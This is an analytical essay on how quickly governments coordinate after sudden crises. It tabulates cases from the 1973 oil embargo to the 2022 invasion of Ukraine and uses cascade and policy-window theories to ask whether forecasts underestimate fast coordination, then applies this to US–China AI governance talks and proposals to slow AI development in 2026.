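Several cases from the earlier sections also meet the rule. Three Mile Island does not because it harmed nobody abroad, and ozone loss and the 2022 chip controls do not because neither began with a sudden event. The table omits the Cold War embargo because it had no clear starting date.

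The table counts days from the date beside each case to the specific measure, not to a promise of talks. For all the Covid-19 rows, the count starts at the WHO's emergency declaration. "Too low" means forecasters expected less or slower coordination than occurred.

| Case and starting date | Passes the rule? | Measure and form | Days to announcement | Days to legal force | Did it last? | Forecast error |
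|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, 17 Oct 1973 | Yes | IEA, binding agreement | 397 | 397, provisionally | Yes | Slightly too high |
| India's nuclear test, 18 May 1974 | Yes | Suppliers' guidelines, voluntary | About 1,370 | None | Yes | No forecast found |
| Three Mile Island, 28 Mar 1979 | No | No joint measure | None | None | Not applicable | No forecast found |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | No | Montreal Protocol, binding agreement | About 850 | About 1,325 | Yes, and tightened | Mostly about right |
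| Chernobyl, 26 Apr 1986 | Yes | Two conventions, binding agreements | 153 | About 184 | Yes | No forecast found |
| Invasion of Kuwait, 2 Aug 1990 | Yes | Embargo, Security Council order | 4 | 4 | Until 2003 | No forecast found |
| Rwanda, 6 Apr 1994 | Yes | Larger UN force, Security Council decision | 41 | 41 | Barely carried out | No forecast found |
| Attacks of 11 Sept 2001 | Yes | Terrorist finance rules, Security Council order | 17 | 17 | Yes | No forecast found |
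| Lehman collapse, 15 Sept 2008 | Yes | Joint rate cut, coalition measure | 23 | 23 | Single action | About right |
| Lehman collapse | Yes | European bank rescues, coalition measure with national schemes | 27 | Varied by country | Temporary by design | Too low |
| Lehman collapse | Yes | G20 summit declaration, not binding | 61 | None | G20 still meets, trade promise broken | Mixed |
| Fukushima, 11 Mar 2011 | Yes | Action plan, not binding | About 195 | None | Ran for about four years | No forecast found |
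| Annexation of Crimea, 18 Mar 2014 | Yes | EU limits on Russian banks, coalition measure | 135 | 135 | Renewed for years | No forecast found |
| Ebola, 23 Mar 2014 | Yes | UN mission and national aid, mostly parallel action | 179 | None | Mission closed in 2015 | No forecast found |
| Refugee crisis, 2 Sept 2015 | Yes | Relocation scheme, EU law by majority vote | 20 | 23 | Ended in 2017, mostly unfulfilled | Too high |
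| Covid-19, 30 Jan 2020 | Yes | School closures, parallel action | 47 on average | About the same | Months | Too low, from memory |
| Covid-19 | Yes | COVAX, pooled buying | 85 | None | Closed in 2023 | Too high |
| Covid-19 | Yes | EU joint borrowing, ratified by all members | 173 | 488 | Yes | No forecast found |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Pandemic Agreement, binding agreement | 1,937 | Not in force | Too early to say | Too high |
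| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 Feb 2022 | Yes | SWIFT cut-off, coalition measure | 2 | 6 | Renewed for years | About right as worded |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Yes | Reserve freeze, coalition measure | 2 | 4 | Yes | No forecast found, but specialists were surprised |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Yes | Technology controls, coalition measure | 0 | 0 in the United States | Yes, with leaks | About right |
| US chip rules, 7 Oct 2022 | No | Japanese and Dutch controls, coalition measure | About 112 | 289 and 329 | Yes, but allies resist more | About right |
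| Copenhagen climate talks, 2009 | No | Political accord, not binding | Missed its deadline | None | Replaced in 2015 | Too high |
| Plastics treaty talks, from 2022 | No | None so far | Missed its deadline | None | Not applicable | Too high |

Thirteen separate crises meet the rule. In five of them (Kuwait, September 2001, the 2008 crisis, the refugee crisis and Ukraine), governments announced a substantial joint measure within 30 days. That is 38%, but with so few crises the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 64%. The count also depends on small choices. Including the EU's first, mild sanctions over Crimea would raise it to six, and starting the Covid-19 clock at Italy's national lockdown would raise it to seven. Leaving out the refugee scheme because governments mostly did not carry it out would lower it to four.

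All five fast responses used existing powers. The Security Council could issue orders, central banks could change interest rates, EU ministers could vote, and finance ministries could impose sanctions. The fastest new treaty took 153 days. Existing powers did not guarantee speed, though. The Security Council punished Iraq in four days but did not act as quickly on Rwanda, where it had the same authority.

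Forecasts exist for 14 of the 25 rows. Six were too high, two were too low, five were about right and one was mixed. Most of the six that were too high were official targets or timetables, and only COVAX also had a published forecast of what its managers expected. Excluding the other five leaves one forecast that was too high and two that were too low, one of which was recalled months afterwards. The reserve freeze would be a third that was too low if the specialists' surprise counted as a forecast. This is too little evidence to establish whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

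The direction of the errors does seem to depend on what was being forecast. Forecasts were too low for decisions that governments took within weeks, and too high for delivering on promises or finishing a treaty. The pattern is plausible, but it only became visible once the outcomes were in the table, so it needs testing on other crises. Thirteen crises are also far fewer than the roughly 60 needed to detect a moderate bias.

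Adding the missing crises would probably lower the share of fast responses. Drezner names the breakdown of Europe's exchange-rate system in the early 1990s as a shock that produced no meaningful cooperation at the time. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction, according to Chatham House. The mass killings in Darfur from 2003 are another candidate for the list. If the list included ten more crises, none with a joint response within 30 days, the share would fall from 38% to 22%.

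## Why fast coordination is hard to foresee

Thirteen crises are too few to show that forecasts are biased in one direction. A good explanation of why crises reliably make forecasts too low could still justify raising them. The third premise of the argument requires that such a cause exists and will persist.

Fast coordination may be hard to foresee for five main reasons: chain reactions among states, brief openings for new policy, secret preparation, public denials, and the habit of judging costs by peacetime standards. Each might make people underestimate how likely fast responses are, or might only make those responses hard to predict. In the second case, forecasts can miss every fast response and still be right on average, as in the example of the hundred crises, and raising the forecast probabilities would make them less accurate.

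### Twenty states waiting for one another

The idea of a threshold cascade comes from sociology. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot, but he thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, elections and walking out of boring lectures.

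Suppose 20 governments are deciding whether to impose a sanction, and each will act only after a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 19, with one government at each. The government with a threshold of 0 acts first, which is enough for the government with a threshold of 1 to follow. Those two are enough for the next, and so on until all 20 have imposed the sanction.

If the state that needed to see one other act instead needs to see two, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 19. The boldest government still acts, but no other will follow a single state, so the total stays at one.

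The average threshold has risen from 9.5 to 9.55. No survey of officials' attitudes could detect that, yet one alliance looks united and the other looks hopeless. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one of his two nearly identical crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

How far a cascade biases forecasts depends on who is forecasting. An analyst who counts only the governments willing to act unprompted will say "one" in both worlds. That is right in the second world and 19 too low in the first, and it is never too high. An analyst who understands cascades but can't see the thresholds is in a different position. Suppose chance sets each of the 20 thresholds, with every number from 0 to 19 equally likely. The probability that at most one state acts is

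0.95²⁰ + 0.90¹⁹ ≈ 49%,

where the first term covers the case in which nobody will start, and the second the case in which exactly one state starts and nobody has a threshold of 1. The probability that all 20 act is

21¹⁹ ÷ 20²⁰ ≈ 13%.

In the remaining 38% of cases, the cascade stops partway. A well-informed analyst would therefore give unanimous action a 13% chance. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but it would look 87 points too low whenever unanimous action occurred.

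Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. If governments behave the same way, a growing split within an alliance can make joint action more likely, because its keenest members become willing to act first.

### Friends, slips and early followers

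People and governments pay more attention to some neighbours than to others. Granovetter allowed for this by giving friends' behaviour more weight than strangers'. With that change, the crowd in which everyone had rioted usually produced a single rioter in his simulations, and the crowd that had stopped at one rioter rarely got past five or ten. An analyst who predicted a large cascade because the thresholds seemed to allow one would therefore usually have overestimated its size.

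Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, changed a different assumption and got nearly the opposite result. They let people make mistakes, sometimes acting before their threshold was met and sometimes failing to act after it was, with both mistakes equally likely. In groups of 100, these mistakes started some cascades that would otherwise have failed but never stopped one that would have succeeded. When a cascade would have stalled because too few people had joined to meet anyone else's threshold, a person who joins too early can meet the next person's threshold and let the cascade continue.

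This is the best theoretical support for the premise. An analyst who knew every government's threshold but forgot that leaders occasionally act on impulse would, on average, forecast too little action. But the effect depends heavily on group size. With 1,000 members, impulsive slips made the outcome almost certain within ten rounds of decisions. With ten members, outcomes still had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points after 100 rounds, compared with 27 when nobody slipped. An alliance of 10 to 30 governments that meets three or four times over a weekend is much closer to the small group, where forecasts can be too low or too high.

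Some evidence suggests that real cascades among governments favour action. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) compares daily data on Covid-19 restrictions and infections in OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. Governments copied one another when they tightened their rules but not when they relaxed them, according to PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*. Anyone who forecast each country separately would therefore have expected too few new restrictions, but would not have made a similar mistake about reopening. This evidence covers only one disease, though, and a frightened government has an obvious reason to copy its neighbours' restrictions but not their reopenings.

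### What people hide

Observers can't measure thresholds if people lie about them. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolutions on this point. In Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*, each person has a private opinion and a public one, and keeping them apart is uncomfortable. Let x be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S the share of people they expect to support it openly. The person will side with the opposition when

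F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

People gain rewards for publicly siding with the opposition or the government, and each side's rewards grow as it gets bigger. They also get satisfaction from being honest about their views. As the opposition grows, people who privately sympathize with it less strongly start to find it worthwhile to speak up. A government that almost everyone dislikes can therefore look secure for decades and then fall within weeks of a minor incident.

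Kuran supports this with some forecasts. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. In early 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great upheaval, which began weeks later. *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the theory to the fall of communism in 1989. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled one another as well as foreigners.

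All these forecasts were too low, but Kuran had deliberately restricted the 1989 paper to revolutions that nobody anticipated. Errors in the other direction are easy to find. In a 1969 essay, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik argued that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't survive until 1984. It lasted until 1991. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran said that many countries have shared the conditions blamed for Iran's revolution without having one. Dozens of people, he added, had set themselves on fire before the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring in December 2010, so an analyst who expected an uprising each time would have been wrong repeatedly.

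In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik (2020) tested the theory in computer simulations and found that cascades were rare but sweeping. The cascades depended considerably more on how much of the population the early followers could see than on the influence of whoever went first. If that holds for governments, analysts who study the leading power are focusing on the wrong state and should spend more time on the second and third states to move.

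Unlike frightened citizens, governments talk to each other in private, as American and European officials did for months before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the views allies hide mostly mislead outsiders. Allies are also under pressure to look united, so they often hide reluctance. The EU governments that voted to relocate refugees in 2015 and then took in very few are a plausible example. When governments exaggerate their enthusiasm, outsiders will forecast more coordination than occurs.

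Kuran's most useful point here may be that after a revolution, people reveal grievances they had concealed, and historians use them to explain why the old regime was bound to fall. Similarly, after states respond quickly to a crisis, officials describe their planning to reporters, the response starts to look predictable, and analysts who were reasonably unsure seem to have missed it. This leaves a lasting impression that analysts underestimated how fast states would coordinate, whether or not they did.

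### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that usually run separately: problems, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when all three meet. Kingdon called these moments policy windows. They are short, and somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through.

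Analysts can underestimate the chance of action after a disaster if they forget that it changes more than one of the conditions for action. Suppose that in an ordinary year there is a 30% chance that leaders see a problem as urgent, a 50% chance that a workable solution exists and a 20% chance that politics favours it. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 3%. If a disaster then makes leaders certain to see the problem as urgent, an analyst who updates only that figure will raise the estimate to 10%. But if public alarm has also raised the chance of favourable politics to 60%, the correct estimate is 30%.

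Analysts make the opposite mistake when they assume that a disaster supplies all three streams, because it rarely supplies the solution. Chatham House finds that crises speed up existing mechanisms but seldom create new ones, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that governments often use these openings to adopt whatever policies are ready and look easy. An analyst can therefore be right that governments will act quickly but wrong about what they will do. Kingdon's account gives no reason to expect forecasts to be too low more often than too high.

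### Long calm and sudden jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who also studied American politics, asked why policy stays the same for years and then changes a great deal at once. In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, specialists and interest groups manage most issues out of public view. Any decision takes effort and agreement, which they call friction, so policy barely responds as problems build up. Then some event brings the issue to national leaders' attention, and policy changes sharply.

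The theory implies that a graph of the sizes of all changes in a policy will have a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes, few moderate changes, and more huge ones than a bell curve would. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a bell curve.

Imagine a budget whose yearly change usually has a standard deviation of 1%, but in one year out of 20, chosen at random, has a standard deviation of 10%. Its kurtosis is about 42. A forecaster who knows the overall standard deviation (about 2.4%) but assumes a bell curve will make errors in both directions:

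| Size of the yearly change | Bell-curve forecast | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3% either way | 22% of years | 4% of years |
| More than 10% either way | About one year in 24,000 | About one year in 63 |

This forecaster expects far too many moderate changes and almost no enormous ones. That could explain why experts seem to always miss the big events even though Tetlock found that they predict too much change.

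International organisations show the same pattern. In *Stability and change in international policy-making*, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2016) collected nearly 20,000 decisions that five general-purpose organisations made between 1980 and 2015. Lundgren, Sommerer and Tallberg examined how the policy output of five organisations changed over the same years and found high kurtosis in every one. Jumps were more frequent in organisations whose rules or membership created more friction. Other researchers have found similar distributions in troop deployments, foreign aid and trade.

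These results are good evidence that cooperation comes in bursts, but weaker evidence about crises, because they measure the size of changes and not the time between a shock and the response. Some large changes are also reductions, and an organisation that suddenly drops a subject adds as much to the kurtosis as one that suddenly takes it up.

### Plans that outsiders cannot see

Governments often prepare measures without announcing them. The 2022 freeze of Russian reserves is the clearest case, because advance notice would have let Russia move its money. The same reasoning applies to export bans, since buyers who expect one will stockpile. It doesn't apply to vaccine pooling or treaties, which governments have to discuss with the people whose help they need.

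Secrecy makes outsiders' forecasts less certain, but not necessarily too low. If outsiders know that governments have a secret plan in one crisis out of five and use half of those plans, they can forecast a 10% chance that a secret plan will be used and be right on average. Their forecasts will be too low only if they overlook secret plans or underestimate how common they are. People tend to reason from what they can see, so their forecasts are plausibly somewhat too low for measures that depend on surprise.

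Governments hide obstacles as well as plans. When allies conceal a quarrel over who will bear the cost of a sanction, outsiders will expect more coordination than they get. Analysts also overlook some preparation that is public. The EU already had its 2014 regulation on Russia in 2022, and many national pandemic plans included school closures. Analysts can correct this part of their error by reading the documents.

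### Steps that governments rule out

A government that privately supports a drastic step may deny it in public to avoid embarrassing a hesitant ally or starting a domestic argument too soon. If analysts took such denials at face value, they would underestimate the chance of fast coordination, and would keep doing so for as long as governments found denial useful.

None of the cases above includes a documented instance of a government publicly ruling out a joint measure it already meant to adopt. Officials' doubts about SWIFT in February 2022 seem to have reflected real European objections, and Germany sincerely opposed common EU debt in 2020 until Merkel changed her mind.

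As Russian troops gathered in late 2021 and early 2022, German leaders did not publicly threaten to stop the Nord Stream 2 pipeline if Russia launched a full-scale invasion, according to *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*. Germany halted it on 22 February, two days before the invasion. But on 7 February, President Biden had said, with Chancellor Olaf Scholz beside him, that an invasion would mean the end of the pipeline. Analysts therefore had a public warning that the pipeline could be stopped, even if they gave more weight to Scholz's silence.

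Governments that want to deter an enemy also have a reason to exaggerate what they will do. In January 2022 a White House official promised that sanctions on Russia would start at the top of the escalation ladder, but the first package in February fell well short. Such threats probably raise analysts' forecasts at least as often as denials lower them.

### Judging by peacetime costs

Analysts often predict whether a government will take a measure by asking how much harm or anger it would cause. In ordinary times this works well, because governments avoid measures like cutting off a trading partner, which hurts exporters, or closing schools, which angers parents.

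In a crisis, leaders risk more by doing nothing, because voters blame them for the harm. Acting becomes less risky when other governments act too, since a firm that loses a market sees its foreign rivals lose it as well. Chatham House adds that authority becomes concentrated for a while, so a few officials can bypass people who would normally block a decision. In Britain, ministers who presented Covid-19 as a security threat gained access to resources they could not otherwise have used. An analyst who assumes leaders face the same incentives as in normal times will repeatedly underestimate what governments do in the first weeks of a crisis. Of the five causes, this is the most likely to make forecasts too low on average.

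The evidence that experts make this mistake about allied governments is thin. The best-documented case concerns an enemy, Russia, which many experts thought would lose too much by invading Ukraine. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of those forecasts by scholars who had thought the same, argues that reasoning from expected losses was not wrong in itself. The most visible facts all suggested a cautious Kremlin, and its growing willingness to take risks was harder to see. Better forecasters had considered several causes at once and questioned their own assumptions.

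Those experts did not expect a weak Western response, but Moscow seems to have relied too heavily on its experience of quieter years. Earlier sanctions had largely spared Russian oil and gas, and in 2021 the Russian sanctions expert Ivan Timofeev wrote that penalties over Georgia, Ukraine and Syria had been "insufficient" to restrain the Kremlin.

Peacetime constraints also return as a crisis goes on. On energy, refugees and vaccine doses, governments held back or broke their promises when they faced large sacrifices at home. An analyst who extrapolates from the first two weeks of a crisis will therefore overestimate what follows. This would explain the pattern among the 25 measures, in which forecasts were too low for quick decisions and too high for delivery. It can't confirm the pattern, because the explanation and the pattern come from the same cases.

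Analysts may not keep underestimating how fast states coordinate. Those who relied on the slow sanctions of 2014 have now also seen the faster ones of 2022, and some may overcorrect.

### Five conditions for an agreement

If crises differ in ways that people can see beforehand, forecasters could do better than giving every one the same probability. A 2025 study of "warning shots", events that make a larger future danger vivid to politicians and the public, tried to find those differences. It concluded that an international agreement is most likely when five conditions hold:

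- **An existing institution.** The IAEA filled this role after Chernobyl.
- **A clear cause.** Investigators could trace the radiation to one reactor, whereas governments still argue about where Covid-19 came from.
- **Harm across borders.** Fallout from Chernobyl reached Scandinavia and Germany. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad, and other countries treated it as something to learn from.
- **Aligned politics.** Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness helped in 1986. Rivalry between the United States and China hindered cooperation in 2020.
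- **A ready solution.** By 1985 UNEP had a forum for an ozone treaty, and companies had begun working on replacements for CFCs.

The study examined four main cases (Three Mile Island, the ozone hole, Chernobyl and Covid-19) and briefly compared them with others, such as SARS and Fukushima. The main cases were chosen partly for their different outcomes, so they can't show how often agreements follow crises.

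Four cases are also too few to show which of the five conditions matter. If a researcher checked 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features of four crises, each as random as a coin toss, the chance that at least one would match the outcomes perfectly is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%. All the conditions held in Chernobyl, so that case can't separate the effect of the IAEA from that of the fallout. The study describes its conditions as overlapping and as a rough map, not a predictive model.

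Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to decide that a condition held. The study treats the ozone hole as a crisis with solutions already available, but when governments signed the treaty, scientists had not yet confirmed the cause of the hole, and DuPont said its substitutes were still years from production. Aligned politics is the hardest condition to judge independently of the outcome, because the usual evidence for it is that governments reached an agreement.

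Chatham House also stresses existing institutions and a clear account of the problem, but it adds that the harm should fall equally on all the major powers, so that none can gain from another's trouble. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States, yet governments agreed on two conventions in five months.

Both lists concern lasting rules more than speed. The warning-shots study is about whether states reached an international agreement, so it doesn't cover the sanctions or the reserve freeze. For fast measures that rely on existing powers, a ready solution and someone with the authority to use it probably matter more than the other conditions.

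A forecaster can check for an institution and a ready solution before a crisis, but the cause and spread of the harm usually become clear only afterwards, sometimes years later. To test properly whether these factors predict fast coordination, someone would have to record which institutions and solutions exist now in many fields, wait for crises, and compare the responses. The record would have to include fields where nobody expects governments to cooperate.

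## Pessimism about rapid AI governance and its record so far

Pessimists about AI governance make two predictions. One is that governments will not agree on binding limits while things are going reasonably well. The other is that they will not act quickly even after an AI disaster. Only the second could be an example of analysts underestimating how fast states coordinate in a crisis. Most published pessimism concerns ordinary times, and several of the best-known pessimists expect governments to do more in a crisis.

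### The case against a preventive treaty

The most detailed argument is in Anton Leicht's 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. Leicht, now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls it "nearly impossible" for governments to agree on meaningful rules before companies deploy very powerful AI.

He largely agrees with Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House about why the United States and China hold back, and adds that smaller countries cannot take the lead instead. Their governments know less about AI than the two leading powers and have little to bargain with, and the Americans or Chinese may suspect that any proposal they make is an attempt to catch up.

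Leicht argues that most governments had not grasped the importance of AI, citing their reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule, the American plan to license advanced chip exports worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access. He thinks governments that understood the stakes would have fought over their places, and that India and the European Union, whose members were split between tiers, should have fought hardest. This is suggestive, but the Biden administration published the rule a week before it left office. Other governments may have been waiting to see whether President Trump would keep it, and he dropped it within four months.

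His argument about timing is stronger. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of products. Once chatbots made AI a matter for heads of government, those leaders reopened compromises that lower officials had reached, and the law nearly failed. A treaty that started with deepfakes and ended with weapons would have to survive several such changes.

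Leicht still expects governments to make narrow deals after something has gone wrong, such as an engineered pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue states or an arms race that has become too expensive. Leaders would strike these deals in "hours of crisis diplomacy", so he wants researchers to draft short proposals that leaders could adopt in part at a meeting at two in the morning.

Leicht's historical examples are better evidence that such deals are narrow than that they are quick. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took under three months to negotiate, but it was signed more than three years after the First World War ended. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme came about 20 months after an interim deal. In one remark that leans towards pessimism about crises, Leicht says a "wake-up call" becomes less likely to move officials as they grow used to progress in AI.

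### Narrow deals, grand bargains and wake-up calls

Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about coordination under present conditions but hopeful about it in a crisis, though they give no probability for either. They accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas. In March 2026 they thought AI was still a peripheral concern to most decision-makers and that this would probably change within 24 months.

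Specialists in relations between the United States and China mostly argue about which talks could work. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and little came of them. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls Geneva "a mismatch", but describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI. It lists what a new dialogue would have to settle, including who attends, whether to discuss chip controls, and what to do about models that anyone can download.

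Singer published his article on 13 May 2026, the day before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing. He thought a grand bargain to end the competition over AI was "neither realistic nor desirable", but that a narrow conversation about extreme risks had become possible because Chinese researchers had begun testing their own models for such risks. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after that summit and before the new talks began, is more cautious. It forecasts that unless each side has agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, endorsement by the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

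Brundage and Werner (2025) were more hopeful in *America First Meets Safety First*, arguing that an AI deal with China could define Trump's legacy, since he had promised to be a peacemaker. They argued that he should try but did not predict that he would. At the other extreme, it is hard to find anyone who has explicitly predicted that governments would fail to respond even to an AI catastrophe. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close, but it argues only against relying on governments to rally. Someone who thought a rally 40% likely would also have good reason not to stake everyone's life on it.

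The argument from past crises clearly applies to few pessimists, because the leading ones either expect governments to do more after a shock or have not said whether they do.

### Summits without rules, 2023 to early 2026

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking every AI developer to pause the training of its most powerful models for six months, but no leading developer did. That November, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI but created no legal duties. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies. In Paris in February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general statement, and Leicht writes that the French hosts dropped the safety agenda. A summit in New Delhi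 in February 2026 also ended without binding rules.

Governments concluded one binding treaty on AI in this period. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation larger than the EU, opened a convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. The convention exempts national defence, lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and does not limit how powerful a model may be. It was therefore already false to say that there was no binding agreement on AI when Leicht and the Chatham House researchers wrote, but the convention did not affect their forecasts, which were about rules that would constrain the leading developers.

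Biden and Xi also agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government said how the other could check that it was keeping to this.

### From Beijing to Washington

At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Two months earlier, Wilkinson and colleagues had written that competition between the two countries had brought discussion of global AI governance to a standstill. That description soon needed revising, though agreeing to talk is one of the easiest things two leaders can do.

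Officials then kept to their timetable. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, narrowed the date to mid-September and reported that the talks would be the first of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed on 21 September that the two sides had met during wider consultations on trade. The talks took place about four months after the leaders' agreement.

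Xi's visit ended with agreement on a further round of talks in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was almost identical but used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs but that analysts found the smaller steps noteworthy.

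The incident channel is similar to the back-channels that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended in March, which they compared to the "red phones" of the Cold War. But they were giving advice, and nobody had forecast a date. So far the channel has an announcement date but no start date. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. Nearly two months after the announcement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Asia Society's forecast of a channel without a process has held up well.

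### The proposal to slow down

Between the Beijing and Washington summits, the leaders of several AI companies asked governments for much more. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after a former Anthropic researcher's post predicting that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade had spread widely. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a speed limit for AI development, or at the very least to agree not to use AI to make biological weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the American government to help coordinate a slowdown and told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI research.

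Both governments dismissed the idea by Monday. Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Trump also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage and put him on speaker, and told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

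The Chinese had their own reasons for suspicion. In his letter, Amodei repeated his view that the United States should not sell China advanced chips, so he was asking Beijing both to slow down alongside a rival and to accept a handicap. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the letter was an attempt to keep a shrinking lead.

A slowdown also had no agreed meaning. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, pointed out that the companies had not settled whether to measure pace by what a model can do, by the computing power behind it, or by how a developer divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. Once they settled that, they would still need a way to check one another and a government willing to enforce the agreement against firms that refused it. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to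 act in time. Singer thought China's refusal might end once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Several people made forecasts in the ten days before Xi's visit. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds "Don't count them out either," which is a fair summary of an uncertain situation but too vague to score as a forecast. Forlini's experts made the more definite forecast that a slowdown was unlikely, and none happened.

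One of them, the technology consultant Paul Triolo, thought that any kind of agreement was "a long way" off. Ten days later the two governments announced the incident channel, so his forecast was too pessimistic if taken literally. But he also explained that the countries had no shared view of the government's role or of how to test models, and they still don't. He was probably talking about an agreement on safety rules, in which case he was right. His remark could easily be listed as a failed prediction, as Singh's remark about SWIFT has been.

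### Pauses by companies

The companies slowed down a little by their own choice. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic is still delaying its next model.

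These are decisions by firms, so they don't count towards any of the three forms of coordination between states. No government ordered them, and no rule stopped a competitor from carrying on. They do show how much a forecast's accuracy depends on whether it is about firms or governments. A prediction in 2023 that no leading developer would voluntarily halt training was right for that year but wrong by 2026, while a prediction that no government would order a halt is still right.

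OpenAI's September stoppage was also a response to a failure of its own safeguards, whereas Amodei and Altman were asking for restraint out of fear of where the technology is going. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to the companies' "new commitments", but most of what the companies described that weekend depended on others joining in.

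### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Four days earlier, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that observers had low expectations of big changes. By 11 November, Bessent had said that the new dialogue on AI was under way, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Governments had thus announced the same dialogue in May, September and November, so counting each announcement as a step would give three steps when there was roughly one.

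Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. BigGo Finance is a market-news site and a weak source for a diplomatic agreement, so "minimum guardrails" may have been a reporter's or an official's shorthand rather than agreed text. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned on the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control.

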